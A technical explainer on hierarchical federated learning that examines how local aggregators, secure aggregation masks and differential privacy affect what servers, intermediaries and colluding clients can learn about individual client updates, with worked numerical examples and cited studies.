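# Hiding individual client updates behind local aggregators in federated learning

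## Federated learning, what updates reveal, and the layer in between

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. In each round, a client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends out only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. A central server combines the updates into the next version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind, where the useful data include everything a person types.

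Federated learning appeals to medicine and finance mostly because the raw data stays with the clients. But each client computes its update from that data, and someone who has the update can sometimes reconstruct the data from it, an attack called gradient inversion. One protection is to keep individual updates away from the central server. An intermediary near the clients combines a group's updates and forwards only their sum or weighted average, called the group sum. How well this protects people depends on who runs the intermediary and how much the group sum still reveals about them.

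### One round of federated averaging

Most systems still build on the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues called federated averaging. One round goes as follows.

1. The central server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model parameters, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ training examples, usually for several steps, and arrives at its own parameters $w_{t+1}^k$.
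3. The client sends its result back.
4. The server takes a weighted average over the clients that took part:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

A client with 300 examples therefore counts three times as much as a client with 100. Writing $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for client $k$'s update turns the same formula into

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k \Delta_k .$$

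If each client takes only one step on all its data, the update is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) times a constant, the negative of the learning rate. This special case is called FedSGD, and many of the attacks below assume it. By letting clients take more steps, McMahan and colleagues cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

The second formula uses the individual $\Delta_k$ only through their weighted sum. The server doesn't need any single client's update, so a system can hide every client's update from it and still train exactly the same model.

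### How an update gives data away

Sometimes a user's data can be read directly from an update. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that if a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient correspond to the words the user typed.

Denser inputs such as photographs take a little algebra. Take a network whose first layer is fully connected, so that every input number feeds every neuron, and give each neuron $j$ a weight vector $w_j$ and a bias $b_j$, a constant it adds. For a single training example $x$ the neuron computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, and the rest of the network turns these values into a loss $\ell$. By the chain rule,

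$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} .$$

The unknown factor $\partial \ell/\partial z_j$ appears in both the weight gradient and the bias gradient, so dividing the first by the second cancels it and leaves the input $x$. If the input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and the factor is −0.4, the client's gradient contains (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias, and dividing each weight entry by the bias entry returns the input exactly. The attacker needs only one neuron with a nonzero bias gradient, and doesn't need the label or any knowledge of the later layers. The division also cancels the learning rate, so the method works on a one-step update as well as on a raw gradient.

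*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) credits the result to Phong and co-authors (2017) and to *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020). *Inverting Gradients* proved that the input to a fully connected layer can be recovered whatever the rest of the network looks like.

Clients usually train on batches, so the ratio is a mixture of all the inputs that activated the neuron, with coefficients that add up to one but may be negative. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use this constraint on the coefficients to improve an attack that searches for the inputs. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero and pass back no gradient when $z_j$ is negative. If only one example in the batch activates such a neuron, the neuron's ratio is that example, and the attacker doesn't need to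 search.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) builds on this loophole. Once the attacker has one image, they compute its gradient, subtract it from the total, and look for neurons that now have just one image left. Each removal can expose more images. Against an untrained network with 1,000 first-layer neurons, a server that only watched recovered on average 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It recovered 94.7% at 128 and 17.5% at 256, but only 1.7% at 128 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A server that tampers with the biases, using one batch of similar data as a guide, recovers more than 90% of images on many datasets in batches of several hundred. The attack requires a fully connected first layer and a single gradient step. Unusual images are recovered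 first because they activate neurons that few other images do.

Few modern image models begin with such a layer. To attack the rest, an attacker starts from a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient points the same way as the client's. Geiping and colleagues used this method to reconstruct recognisable photographs from trained deep networks, and even recovered a few images from a gradient averaged over 100. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports less alarming results. Even with known labels and a batch of one, the attacks mostly produced noise. Of five current ImageNet classifiers, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch removed it. Three object detectors resisted the attacks completely when clients trained them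 in the normal way.

These negative results have stated limits. They cover only vision, exclude attackers with a generative model of the client's data, and do not extend to the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging, which resemble the designs that did leak. The danger is therefore real for some models and close to nil for others, and decision-makers often cannot tell which kind they have. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the project did not continue past the pilot.

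### The layer in between

In a flat system, where every client sends its update directly to the central server, 1,000 clients produce 1,000 updates per round. If those clients are split into 20 groups of 50, each with its own intermediary, the server receives only 20 group sums. The resulting model is the same. If every client has 100 examples, each client's weight in the flat average is 100/100,000 = 0.001. In the layered version, each client has a weight of 100/5,000 = 0.02 within its group, and each group has a weight of 5,000/100,000 = 0.05 at the server, so the client's overall weight is still 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

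The arrangement began as a way to reduce communication. In *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the intermediary is an edge server, such as one at a mobile base station. The link from phone to base station is fast and efficient, while the link to a distant data centre is slow and unpredictable, so the algorithm averages models within each group after every $\kappa_1$ local steps and averages across groups in the cloud only after every $\kappa_2$ group averages. With $\kappa_2 = 1$, this is ordinary federated averaging. Larger values let the groups' models drift apart between cloud rounds, more so where their data differ, but in the experiments both training time and the devices' energy use fell compared with a cloud-only system.

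Google's production system also used intermediate aggregators, but its purpose was to handle more devices. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a "Master Aggregator" process that starts other Aggregator processes and divides the phones among them, so that rounds can grow to tens of thousands of devices. Keeping updates only in memory removes one target for an attacker inside the data centre, but clients still have to trust a single company because the aggregators are part of the central operator's own software.

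Wainakh, Grube and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Privacy via Hierarchical Federated Learning*, proposed the hierarchy as a privacy measure. They observed that earlier three-layer designs had not made privacy a main goal. They argue that only the lowest layer of servers receives individual updates, while everything above handles aggregates, which also helps to conceal who took part. That lowest layer can be a party the users have more reason to trust, such as a neighbourhood router, a hospital's gateway, a client elected by the others, or a local server that users pick themselves, as on the social network Mastodon. The paper is a short position paper without experiments, and its proposal assumes that people trust nearby servers more than distant ones. When they have no reason to, how a system picks its intermediaries matters a great deal. An intermediary that receives plain updates can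 also run every attack described above, so the proposal moves the exposure to a different party unless the clients hide their updates from the intermediary as well.

### Attackers

*Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi, 2024) identifies three possible attackers: the server, which receives the updates; another client, which receives the global model and can look for traces of other people's data in it; and an outsider listening on the network, against whom ordinary encryption of the traffic is enough. An intermediary between the clients and the server adds a fourth possible attacker.

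An attacker's behavior matters as much as its position. An honest-but-curious party, like the server in Valadi and colleagues' experiments, follows the protocol but tries to infer what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party breaks the protocol, for example by sending clients a doctored model, as in the tampering variant of the peeling attack, or by lying about which clients are still online. Parties collude when they pool their secrets.

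Sums are especially vulnerable to collusion. If 49 clients in a group of 50 share their updates with whoever holds the group sum, that party can subtract them to get the remaining client's update. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because the protocol is meant to reveal the sum. Protocols therefore state a collusion threshold $T$, the maximum number of clients that can collude with an attacker without breaking the privacy guarantee.

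### Secure aggregation by pairwise masks

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. Most later work starts from the version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016). Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

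Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 8 and 4, each a whole number between 0 and 33. They do all arithmetic modulo 100, so 108 becomes 8 and −14 becomes 86. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 31, clients 1 and 3 on 72, and clients 2 and 3 on 46.

| Client | Value | Masks | Number sent (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +31 +72 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | −31 +46 | 23 |
| 3 | 4 | −72 −46 | 86 |
| Total | 17 | 0 | 117, which is 17 |

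The server adds 8, 23 and 86 and gets the right answer. Each number alone reveals nothing about the client's value, because a mask drawn uniformly from 0 to 99 makes every result equally likely. If client 3 colludes with the server, they can remove the masks 72 and 46 from the other two messages, but the mask 31 remains. They learn only that the other two values sum to 13, which they could already have worked out from the total and client 3's own value.

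A real update is a vector of perhaps millions of numbers, which the clients first clip, scale and round to integers. The modulus has to exceed the largest possible sum, or the total would wrap around. To avoid exchanging millions of masks, each pair of clients agrees on one short secret by a Diffie–Hellman exchange (a standard way to establish a shared secret over a public channel) and expands it into as many pseudorandom masks as it needs. Each client also multiplies its update by $n_k$ and sends $n_k$ itself in the same masked form, which gives the server the two sums that federated averaging requires.

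When phones drop out, the masks no longer cancel. If client 3 disappears after the masks are in place, the server has 8 + 23 = 31 where it wants 13. Clients prepare for this by splitting their secrets into shares for one another, so that any $t$ shares rebuild a secret and fewer reveal nothing. The survivors send the server their shares of client 3's masks, and the server removes the leftover 18. But if client 3's message was merely late, the server now holds both the message and its masks, and can read client 3's value, 4. So every client adds a second, private mask and splits that into shares too. For each client, the server may ask the others for shares of one kind of mask or the other, and honest clients never give both.

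The threshold $t$ must rise with the strength of the attacker. It must exceed half the clients against an honest-but-curious server. Bonawitz and colleagues put it at two thirds against a server that falsely reports which clients have dropped out, and at four fifths if that server can also read some clients' memory. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

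### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation delivers the exact sum, and an exact sum can be telling. In a keyboard model it shows that somebody in the group typed a certain rare word, though not who. Differential privacy limits what the result itself can reveal. Call two datasets neighbours if one of them contains one person's data and the other does not, and they are otherwise the same. A randomised procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

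$$P(A(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in E) + \delta .$$

An observer would be nearly as likely to draw any given conclusion from the output if the person had not taken part. The probabilities may differ by about 10% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and by a factor of 2.7 with $\varepsilon = 1$. The term $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions and is usually set below one over the number of records.

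The standard way to achieve this in training is the Gaussian mechanism, which has two steps. The first is clipping: scale down any contribution $g$ whose length exceeds a limit $C$,

$$\bar g = \frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g \rVert_2 / C)} .$$

With $C = 1$, a contribution of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.6 stays the same. Adding or removing one contribution can then change the sum by at most $C$. The second step adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum, then divides by the number of contributions. The pseudocode in *Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the same noise after dividing, which for a batch of 32 is 32 times as much noise as the method requires.

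For a single release with $\varepsilon$ below 1, a classical result is that $\sigma$ slightly above $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ is enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is about 9.7. Training takes many rounds, and each uses more of the privacy budget, so real systems track the total. The guarantee covers a single training example if a contribution is that example's gradient, and all of a client's data if a contribution is the client's whole update.

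Noise reduces accuracy. For a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl) and a fixed learning rate, Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, bound the excess loss by a term that grows with the square of $\sigma C$ and does not vanish however long training continues. But the noise seems to stop reconstruction even when the formal guarantee is weak. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues ran an inversion attack on a small network trained on MNIST digits, with $\varepsilon$ at 8, 25 and 50. Even $\varepsilon = 8$ allows probabilities to differ by a factor of almost 3,000, yet clipping and noise made the attack much less effective, with a moderate loss of accuracy on a separate image-classification task. A variant that scaled the noise to the size of each parameter kept its accuracy but failed to stop the attack.

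In a three-layer system, the client, the intermediary or the central server can add the noise, and whichever one adds it has the exact numbers before doing so.

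## What each party sees when intermediaries forward group sums

The simplest three-layer system uses no masks or noise. Clients send their updates to an intermediary, the intermediary averages them, and the central server averages the averages. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024) describes a typical version, in which the intermediaries are edge servers that each cover an area.

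1. The central server sends the current model $w_t$ to the intermediaries, which pass it down.
2. Each intermediary chooses which clients in its area will take part.
3. Each chosen client $k$ trains on its $n_k$ examples and sends its update $\Delta_k$, together with the count $n_k$, to its intermediary.
4. Intermediary $g$ computes the group's total count and weighted average:

$$N_g = \sum_{k \in g} n_k, \qquad D_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{k \in g} n_k \Delta_k .$$

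5. The intermediary sends $D_g$ and $N_g$ to the central server, which weights each group by its count and adds the result to $w_t$.

Nothing about the model changes, provided each client belongs to exactly one group. In the server's calculation, the $N_g$ in the group's weight cancels the $N_g$ that the intermediary divided by:

$$\sum_g \frac{N_g}{n} D_g = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{k \in g} n_k \Delta_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k n_k \Delta_k .$$

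The right-hand side is the flat system's formula. The cancellation works only if the server uses the correct weights, so the intermediary has to disclose how many examples its group holds. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Privacy*, Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) require their design to agree with the flat model. Their pseudocode gives every group the same weight, which meets this requirement only when the groups carry equal weight in the flat system, and they assume groups of equal size.

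### An example with six clients

Suppose the model has a single parameter and six clients form two groups.

| Client | Group | Examples | Update | Examples × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | A | 100 | −2 | −200 |
| 3 | A | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| 4 | B | 50 | 6 | 300 |
| 5 | B | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| 6 | B | 50 | −2 | −100 |

Intermediary A gets a total of 800 over 400 examples and reports an average of 2. Intermediary B gets 1,000 over 200 examples and reports 5. The server computes (400 × 2 + 200 × 5)/600 = 3, the same result a flat system would get from 1,800/600. Giving the two groups equal weight would produce 3.5, which is too high because group B has half as much data as group A.

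Intermediary A sees its clients' updates of 4, −2 and 3, knows which client sent each, and can run gradient inversion on all of them. The server sees 2 and 5 and cannot tell which three updates produced the 2. If the six clients had used flat secure aggregation, the server would have learned only the total of 1,800 over 600 examples, and nobody would have seen an individual update.

When the new model arrives, intermediary A can also work out group B's total if it knows that the system holds 600 examples. The model has moved by 3, so the total for both groups is 3 × 600 = 1,800, and subtracting group A's 800 leaves exactly 1,000 for group B. With 20 groups, the same subtraction gives only the combined total of the other 19. Client 1 can likewise subtract its own 400 from 1,800 to get the sum of the other five clients' updates, then try to reconstruct their data from that sum. Chandrasekaran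 and colleagues consider this attack on the global model.

### When a group averages several times before reporting

When a group averages more than once per report ($\kappa_2 > 1$ in the algorithm of Liu and colleagues), the equality with the flat system usually no longer holds. After the first group average, members continue from their group's model instead of the global one, so their gradients usually differ from those in the flat system.

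For example, suppose two groups have equal weight, one with gradient $w - 8$ and the other with gradient $3w$, so that the combined loss is lowest at $w = 2$. Starting from $w = 4$ with a learning rate of 0.25, the flat system moves to 3, then to 2.5, and keeps approaching 2. If the groups take both steps separately, one goes from 4 to 5 to 5.75 and the other from 4 to 1 to 0.25, which gives an average of 3. If they keep taking two steps between global averages, the model converges to about 2.55 instead of 2. The convergence bound that Liu and colleagues prove also leaves a gap, however long training lasts, when the step size is fixed and clients' data differ.

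Their analysis also indicates how to keep the drift small. One part of the bound comes from differences between groups and grows exponentially with $\kappa_1 \kappa_2$, the number of local steps between global averages. The other part comes from differences between clients in the same group and grows exponentially with $\kappa_1$, the number of local steps between group averages, but only quadratically with $\kappa_2$. For a fixed number of local steps between global averages, more frequent group averaging therefore gives a smaller bound. If each group's data resembles the whole population's, groups can report rarely without much harm.

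Reporting less often also changes what each party can see. The central server gets one report covering $\kappa_2$ group rounds, while the intermediary gets $\kappa_2$ separate updates from every client. Clients receive their group's model after each group average. In the six-client example, client 1 would learn that group A's average is 2. If it knows the group's example count, it can subtract its own 400 from the group total of 800 and find that the contributions of clients 2 and 3 add up to 400. When the group reports after a single average, client 1 can work out at most the sum of the other five clients' contributions.

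### Who sees what

The following table applies to 1,000 clients in 20 groups of 50. Clients send plain updates, and each report contains one group average. All attackers are honest-but-curious.

| Attacker | Individual updates | Group sums | Identities | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | None | All 20 | The 20 intermediaries, and the clients if it picks them | Yes |
| One intermediary | Those of its 50 clients | Its own | Its 50 clients | Yes |
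| Eavesdropper between a client and its intermediary | That client's, if the link is unencrypted | None | The client's network address | If the link is unencrypted |
| Eavesdropper between an intermediary and the server | None | That group's, if the link is unencrypted | The intermediary's network address | If the link is unencrypted |
| Another client | Only its own | None | None, unless members know each other | Yes |
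| Central server colluding with one intermediary | Those of the 50 clients in that group | All 20 | Those 50 clients | Yes |

Ordinary link encryption stops both eavesdroppers. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, prevents outsiders from reading or altering messages in transit, as Bortzmeyer (2026) explains in *RFC 9846 : The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a commentary on the current standard. Designers often assume this protection. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), for instance, assumes TLS-style connections between server and clients and therefore rules out eavesdropping by outsiders or curious clients.

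A few details still leak, including the domain name of the server a device contacts. According to the RFC Editor's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, TLS 1.3 sends this name in plain text unless the device and the server use an extension that encrypts it. Someone watching a phone's connection could therefore learn that the phone is contacting a particular hospital's training server, for example, without learning anything about the update.

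Encrypting the link also doesn't hide updates from the intermediary, which must decrypt them before averaging. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) notes that encrypted transmission reduces the risk of interception, but a server can still draw inferences from the updates it decrypts. In a three-layer system, the same applies to the intermediary.

### Groups that hide nobody

A group of one gives its member no protection from the central server, because the average of one update is the update itself. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that when there are as many groups as clients, the server sees every client's gradient, as in a flat system.

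Such groups occur in practice. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) examines how real federations divide into regions. A consortium organised by country has regions of 30, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 members. Fed-ISIC2019, a public medical benchmark with six clinical sites, has regions of 3, 1, 1 and 1 when the sites are grouped by hospital, so the group sums would not hide the individual updates of half the sites.

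A large group can also shrink to one for a single round. Suppose each of the 1,000 clients takes part in a given round with probability 1/10, independently of the others. A group of 50 will have exactly one participant with probability

$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{49} \approx 0.029 .$$

With 20 groups, at least one has a single participant in about 44% of rounds, and each time the server receives that client's raw update. The intermediary can prevent this by drawing a fixed number of clients, such as 5 of its 50, and withholding its report if too few reply. Dropouts are much less of a problem once a group has enough participants. If eight clients start a round and each drops out with probability 0.1, the chance that exactly one remains is $8 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^7$, or 7.2 in 10 million. *Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020) gives the same figure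 for groups of eight and treats it as negligible.

A group needs more than two participants if its members learn the group's result, because in a group of two each member can subtract its own update to find the other's. *SAFE* (2021), a protocol that lets subgroups aggregate in parallel, therefore requires at least three members in each subgroup to keep its privacy guarantee.

A large group does not protect a client if the other members collude with the server. In the six-client example, suppose clients 1 and 2 tell the central server what they sent. The server subtracts 400 and −200 from group A's total of 800, which leaves 600. If it also knows the counts, it divides by client 3's 200 examples to get client 3's update, which is 3. The attack works even if the intermediary is honest, because it needs only a correct report from the intermediary. With flat secure aggregation, the same two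 clients and the server would get 1,800 − 200 = 1,600, the sum of four clients. In the larger system, isolating one client takes 49 colluding clients when the server has group sums and 999 when it has only the total.

An intermediary can read its own clients' updates without help. If it passes them to the central server, the server sees those 50 clients' updates individually, as it would in a flat system, but still sees only group sums for the other 950. If one company runs the server and all 20 intermediaries, it can read all 1,000 clients' updates.

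*Private Aggregation in Hierarchical Wireless Federated Learning with Partial and Full Collusion* (Egger, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines privacy for this setting, with mobile base stations as intermediaries. Under partial collusion, a limited number of clients may pool information with a limited number of base stations or with the central server, but the server and stations never pool information with each other. Under full collusion, all of these parties may work together. In both cases, the colluding parties should learn nothing about the honest clients beyond the sum of their updates and what the colluding clients' own data already implies.

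Plain forwarding fails even the weaker definition, because a single base station sees each of its clients' updates and the central server, without help from any other party, sees group sums instead of one total. Egger and colleagues fix this by having each client connect to several base stations and split what it sends among them, so that no station can decode an update alone.

### Twenty sums or one total

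When group sums are forwarded, the intermediaries, rather than the central server, thus see the raw updates. This helps clients who trust their intermediary more than the server, but the server still learns more than it would under flat secure aggregation. It can add the 20 group sums to get the total, but it could not recover the group sums from the total alone.

Wainakh and colleagues argue that secure aggregation becomes less necessary, or even unnecessary, in the upper layers of a hierarchy because those layers process only aggregates. This is true for individual updates, as long as each group has several honest participants and the intermediary does not share what it receives. But the upper layers still see finer detail than they need to train the model.

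*Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* measures this loss of privacy with a score called inference robustness. Flat secure aggregation scores 1, which means the server cannot obtain any part of the average model of any subset of users. The paper's grouped protocol scores $(G-2)/G$ for $G$ groups, or 0.9 for 20 groups, even though it uses cryptography to limit what the server can isolate. Plain forwarding gives the server the full average of every group.

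Rangwala and colleagues bound how much an observer can learn in one round about a sensitive property of a client's dataset, such as the share of patients with some diagnosis, when clients clip their updates and add noise before sending them. If a sum pools the noise of $m$ equally weighted clients with the same noise multiplier $\sigma$, the part of the bound that comes from the updates is $2/(m\sigma^2)$. Masks that let the server recover only the global sum pool the noise of the whole federation. In the running example, this raises $m$ from 50 to 1,000 and makes this part of the bound 20 times lower than with group sums. The rest of the bound covers what other clients' data already reveal about the client, and pooling does not change it. These are upper limits on leakage under the paper's assumptions, and the actual leakage may be much smaller.

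Wainakh and colleagues' argument fits a hierarchy with more levels better. If four regional servers each combined the reports of five intermediaries, the central server would see four sums, each over 250 clients. The regional servers would still see sums over 50 clients, so clients would also have to consider who runs the regional servers.

Wainakh and colleagues point out that letting the server see group sums also has a benefit, since it can check them for signs of tampering, exclude a suspicious group and carry on training with the others. A server that sees only one total can't do this. But the checks work best when groups are small, and small groups hide their members less. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) describes this trade-off in an earlier scheme that aggregates by subgroup, where larger subgroups make it easier for an attacker to hide a malicious model among honest ones.

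### Are the clients' identities hidden?

Wainakh and colleagues also claim that aggregating in stages conceals who took part, but this depends first on who selects the participants. In ordinary federated averaging, the central server selects them, so adding intermediaries does not hide anyone's participation. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that if the server colludes with clients, the colluding parties know directly who the honest clients are, because the server selects and informs the participants in every round. If the edge servers make the selection, as in the procedure at the start of this section, the central server need not receive the participants' names, but it still knows which hospital group or country each sum came from.

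*Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, by Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, describes systems that improve privacy by spreading information among several parties, so that a user's identity is separate from the user's data. Hiding names from the central server achieves this only partly, because with plain updates the server holds data without names but the intermediary holds both.

An intermediary has to combine client updates, because removing names alone is not enough to hide who sent them. In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023) studied systems in which a shuffler strips identities from individual updates before they reach the server. They clustered the anonymous gradients from federated language models trained on two text collections, which easily broke the anonymity. Training with differential privacy gave a practical defence.

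Sums are harder to link to people than individual updates, but repeated sums can still identify contributors. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a server can work out which users took part in which rounds from the aggregated updates and summary statistics about devices, which operators commonly collect for monitoring and debugging. The server can then separate individual users' updates from the sums. The attack worked in settings with up to thousands of participants. So a central server that receives device statistics may be able to work out who took part even when intermediaries select the clients.

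*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) assumes that the server knows which clients take part in each round. The server follows the protocol and sees only one aggregate per round. Because the set of clients changes, each round gives it a new equation in the clients' unknown contributions. The attack estimates a few features of each client's update that indicate a property of interest, rather than solving for complete updates, which change as training proceeds. It identified clients whose training data included a particular record more accurately than an earlier approach that first reconstructed each client's average update.

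Group sums make such equations easier to solve. Each group's sums involve only 50 unknown clients, so if contributions stayed the same, the server would need at least 50 rounds to separate them, compared with at least 1,000 if it saw only the total. In practice contributions change, so the server gets estimates and needs more rounds for good ones. The server cannot separate clients this way if the same 50 take part in every round, because it keeps seeing the same combination, but it may then easily find out who they are.

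## What a group's sum still reveals about one member

When every party follows the protocol, the central server receives a correct sum from each group of 50 and can't read any member's update directly. But the better it can predict the other 49 updates, the more closely it can estimate the remaining one by subtracting its predictions from the sum.

### How much one round reveals on average

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure the leak with mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a single round of FedSGD, they bound the mutual information between one client's update and the sum of $N$ clients' updates by

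$$I \le \frac{d^*}{2}\ln\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} .$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in each client's batch, $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the clients' gradients vary, and $C$ depends on the shape of the gradients' distribution. The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Because $d^*$ can be much smaller than the number of model parameters, a model ten times larger doesn't necessarily leak ten times more.

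The leading term can be derived by assuming that the gradients follow a normal distribution and that each client's gradient has variance $v$ in each of the $d^*$ directions. The sum then has variance $Nv$ in each direction. If the server knew one client's gradient, only the other $N-1$ would remain uncertain, with variance $(N-1)v$. A normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy (the amount of uncertainty) $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so knowing that gradient would reduce the entropy of the sum by $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$ per direction. The other term corrects for gradients that are not exactly normal. It shrinks as batches grow, because averages over more examples are closer to normal.

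For a group of 50, the leading term is $0.0101\,d^*$ nats. For all 1,000 clients it is $0.0005\,d^*$ nats, about 20 times smaller. The correction shrinks by almost the same factor, 999/49. If $d^*$ is 10,000, the leading term allows the group's sum to reveal 146 bits about one member's update, while the sum over all 1,000 clients can reveal only 7.2 bits. Rangwala and colleagues' bound for noisy updates changes by the same factor.

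The $N$ in the formula counts only clients who are present and honest, since the server can subtract the updates of any client that colludes with it. If half the group drops out or colludes, the leading term doubles. With two honest clients left it is $0.35\,d^*$, and with one it is infinite because the server then has that client's update. If only 5 of the 50 members are sampled in each round, the leading term for those five is $0.11\,d^*$, 11 times higher than when all 50 take part. Each member takes part in only a tenth of the rounds, so the total over a long training run is about the same.

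The bound assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that each sends a single gradient. It also restricts the gradients' distribution. One sufficient condition is that the coordinates become independent after a linear rescaling removes the correlations between them. Elkordy and colleagues point out that the theory supporting this condition requires a smooth loss function, which excludes networks with ReLU neurons, including many used in practice.

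They also estimated the leak in experiments on networks that do use ReLU. They split MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, among up to 50 simulated clients and trained a small neural network to estimate the mutual information. With batches of 32 and more than 20 clients, one round of FedSGD leaked less than 5% of the information in a client's batch on CIFAR-10, and less than 2% on MNIST. With federated averaging the figure was below 0.1%, mainly because the percentage is then of the information in the client's whole dataset instead of one batch. Adding clients also reduced the leak when their data differed, including on FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by 3,500 people. As the estimated leak fell, a reconstruction attack on the MNIST sums got worse at nearly the same rate.

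Five percent of a batch can be a lot of information. The same estimator measures 1,403 bits in one CIFAR-10 image, so a batch of 32 has about 44,900 bits, and 5% of that is about 2,200. A yes-or-no question about a client takes one bit to answer. With more than 20 clients, the leak on CIFAR-10 fell from around 12% of a batch of 16 to under 1% of a batch of 256. In bits, that is a change from about 2,700 to something under 3,600, so the number of bits leaked may not have fallen. The larger batch still helps each image, because the leak is spread over more of them. The estimator works by raising a lower bound on the mutual information, so it can also report too little if its training stops early.

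### Why a small average does not protect an unusual client

Mutual information averages over all the datasets a client might have, and rare cases barely affect the average. Suppose one client in 1,000 uses a certain rare word, and the server can always tell from the sum whether a particular client did. If the client used the word, the server learns this with certainty. But on average the server learns only 0.011 bits, because it was already 99.9% sure that any given client hadn't used the word.

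Elkordy and colleagues construct a case in which three clients' updates are zero at the same positions and the fourth client's update is not. The sum at those positions is the fourth client's update alone, so an attacker can tell with certainty which of two candidate updates that differ there the client sent. Because differential privacy has to hold in the worst case, secure aggregation alone cannot guarantee it.

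They argue that such alignments are very unlikely in practice, and that clients with identically distributed data would nearly always share the same zeros. This is reasonable for dense image models but less convincing for a keyboard model, where the entries for a word that nobody typed are exactly zero, or for a hospital that treats a disease its neighbours don't. These clients break the assumption of identically distributed data, and a leak would also harm them most.

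An unusual client is less likely to be unique in a larger sum. If each client independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the rare word, then a client who uses it is the only one in its group of 50 with probability $0.999^{49}$, or 95%. Among all 1,000 clients, the probability is 37%. The group sum also narrows the search to 50 people, which may be enough for an attacker with some outside knowledge of them.

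### Testing whether a record was in the sum

In membership inference, the attacker already has a particular record, such as one patient's scan, and wants to know if somebody trained on it. Masks stop this attack on individual messages. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports that attackers guessed membership correctly about 61% to 70% of the time from plain CIFAR-10 updates, but about 50% of the time from masked ones, which is no better than chance. But the attacker can run the test on the sum instead.

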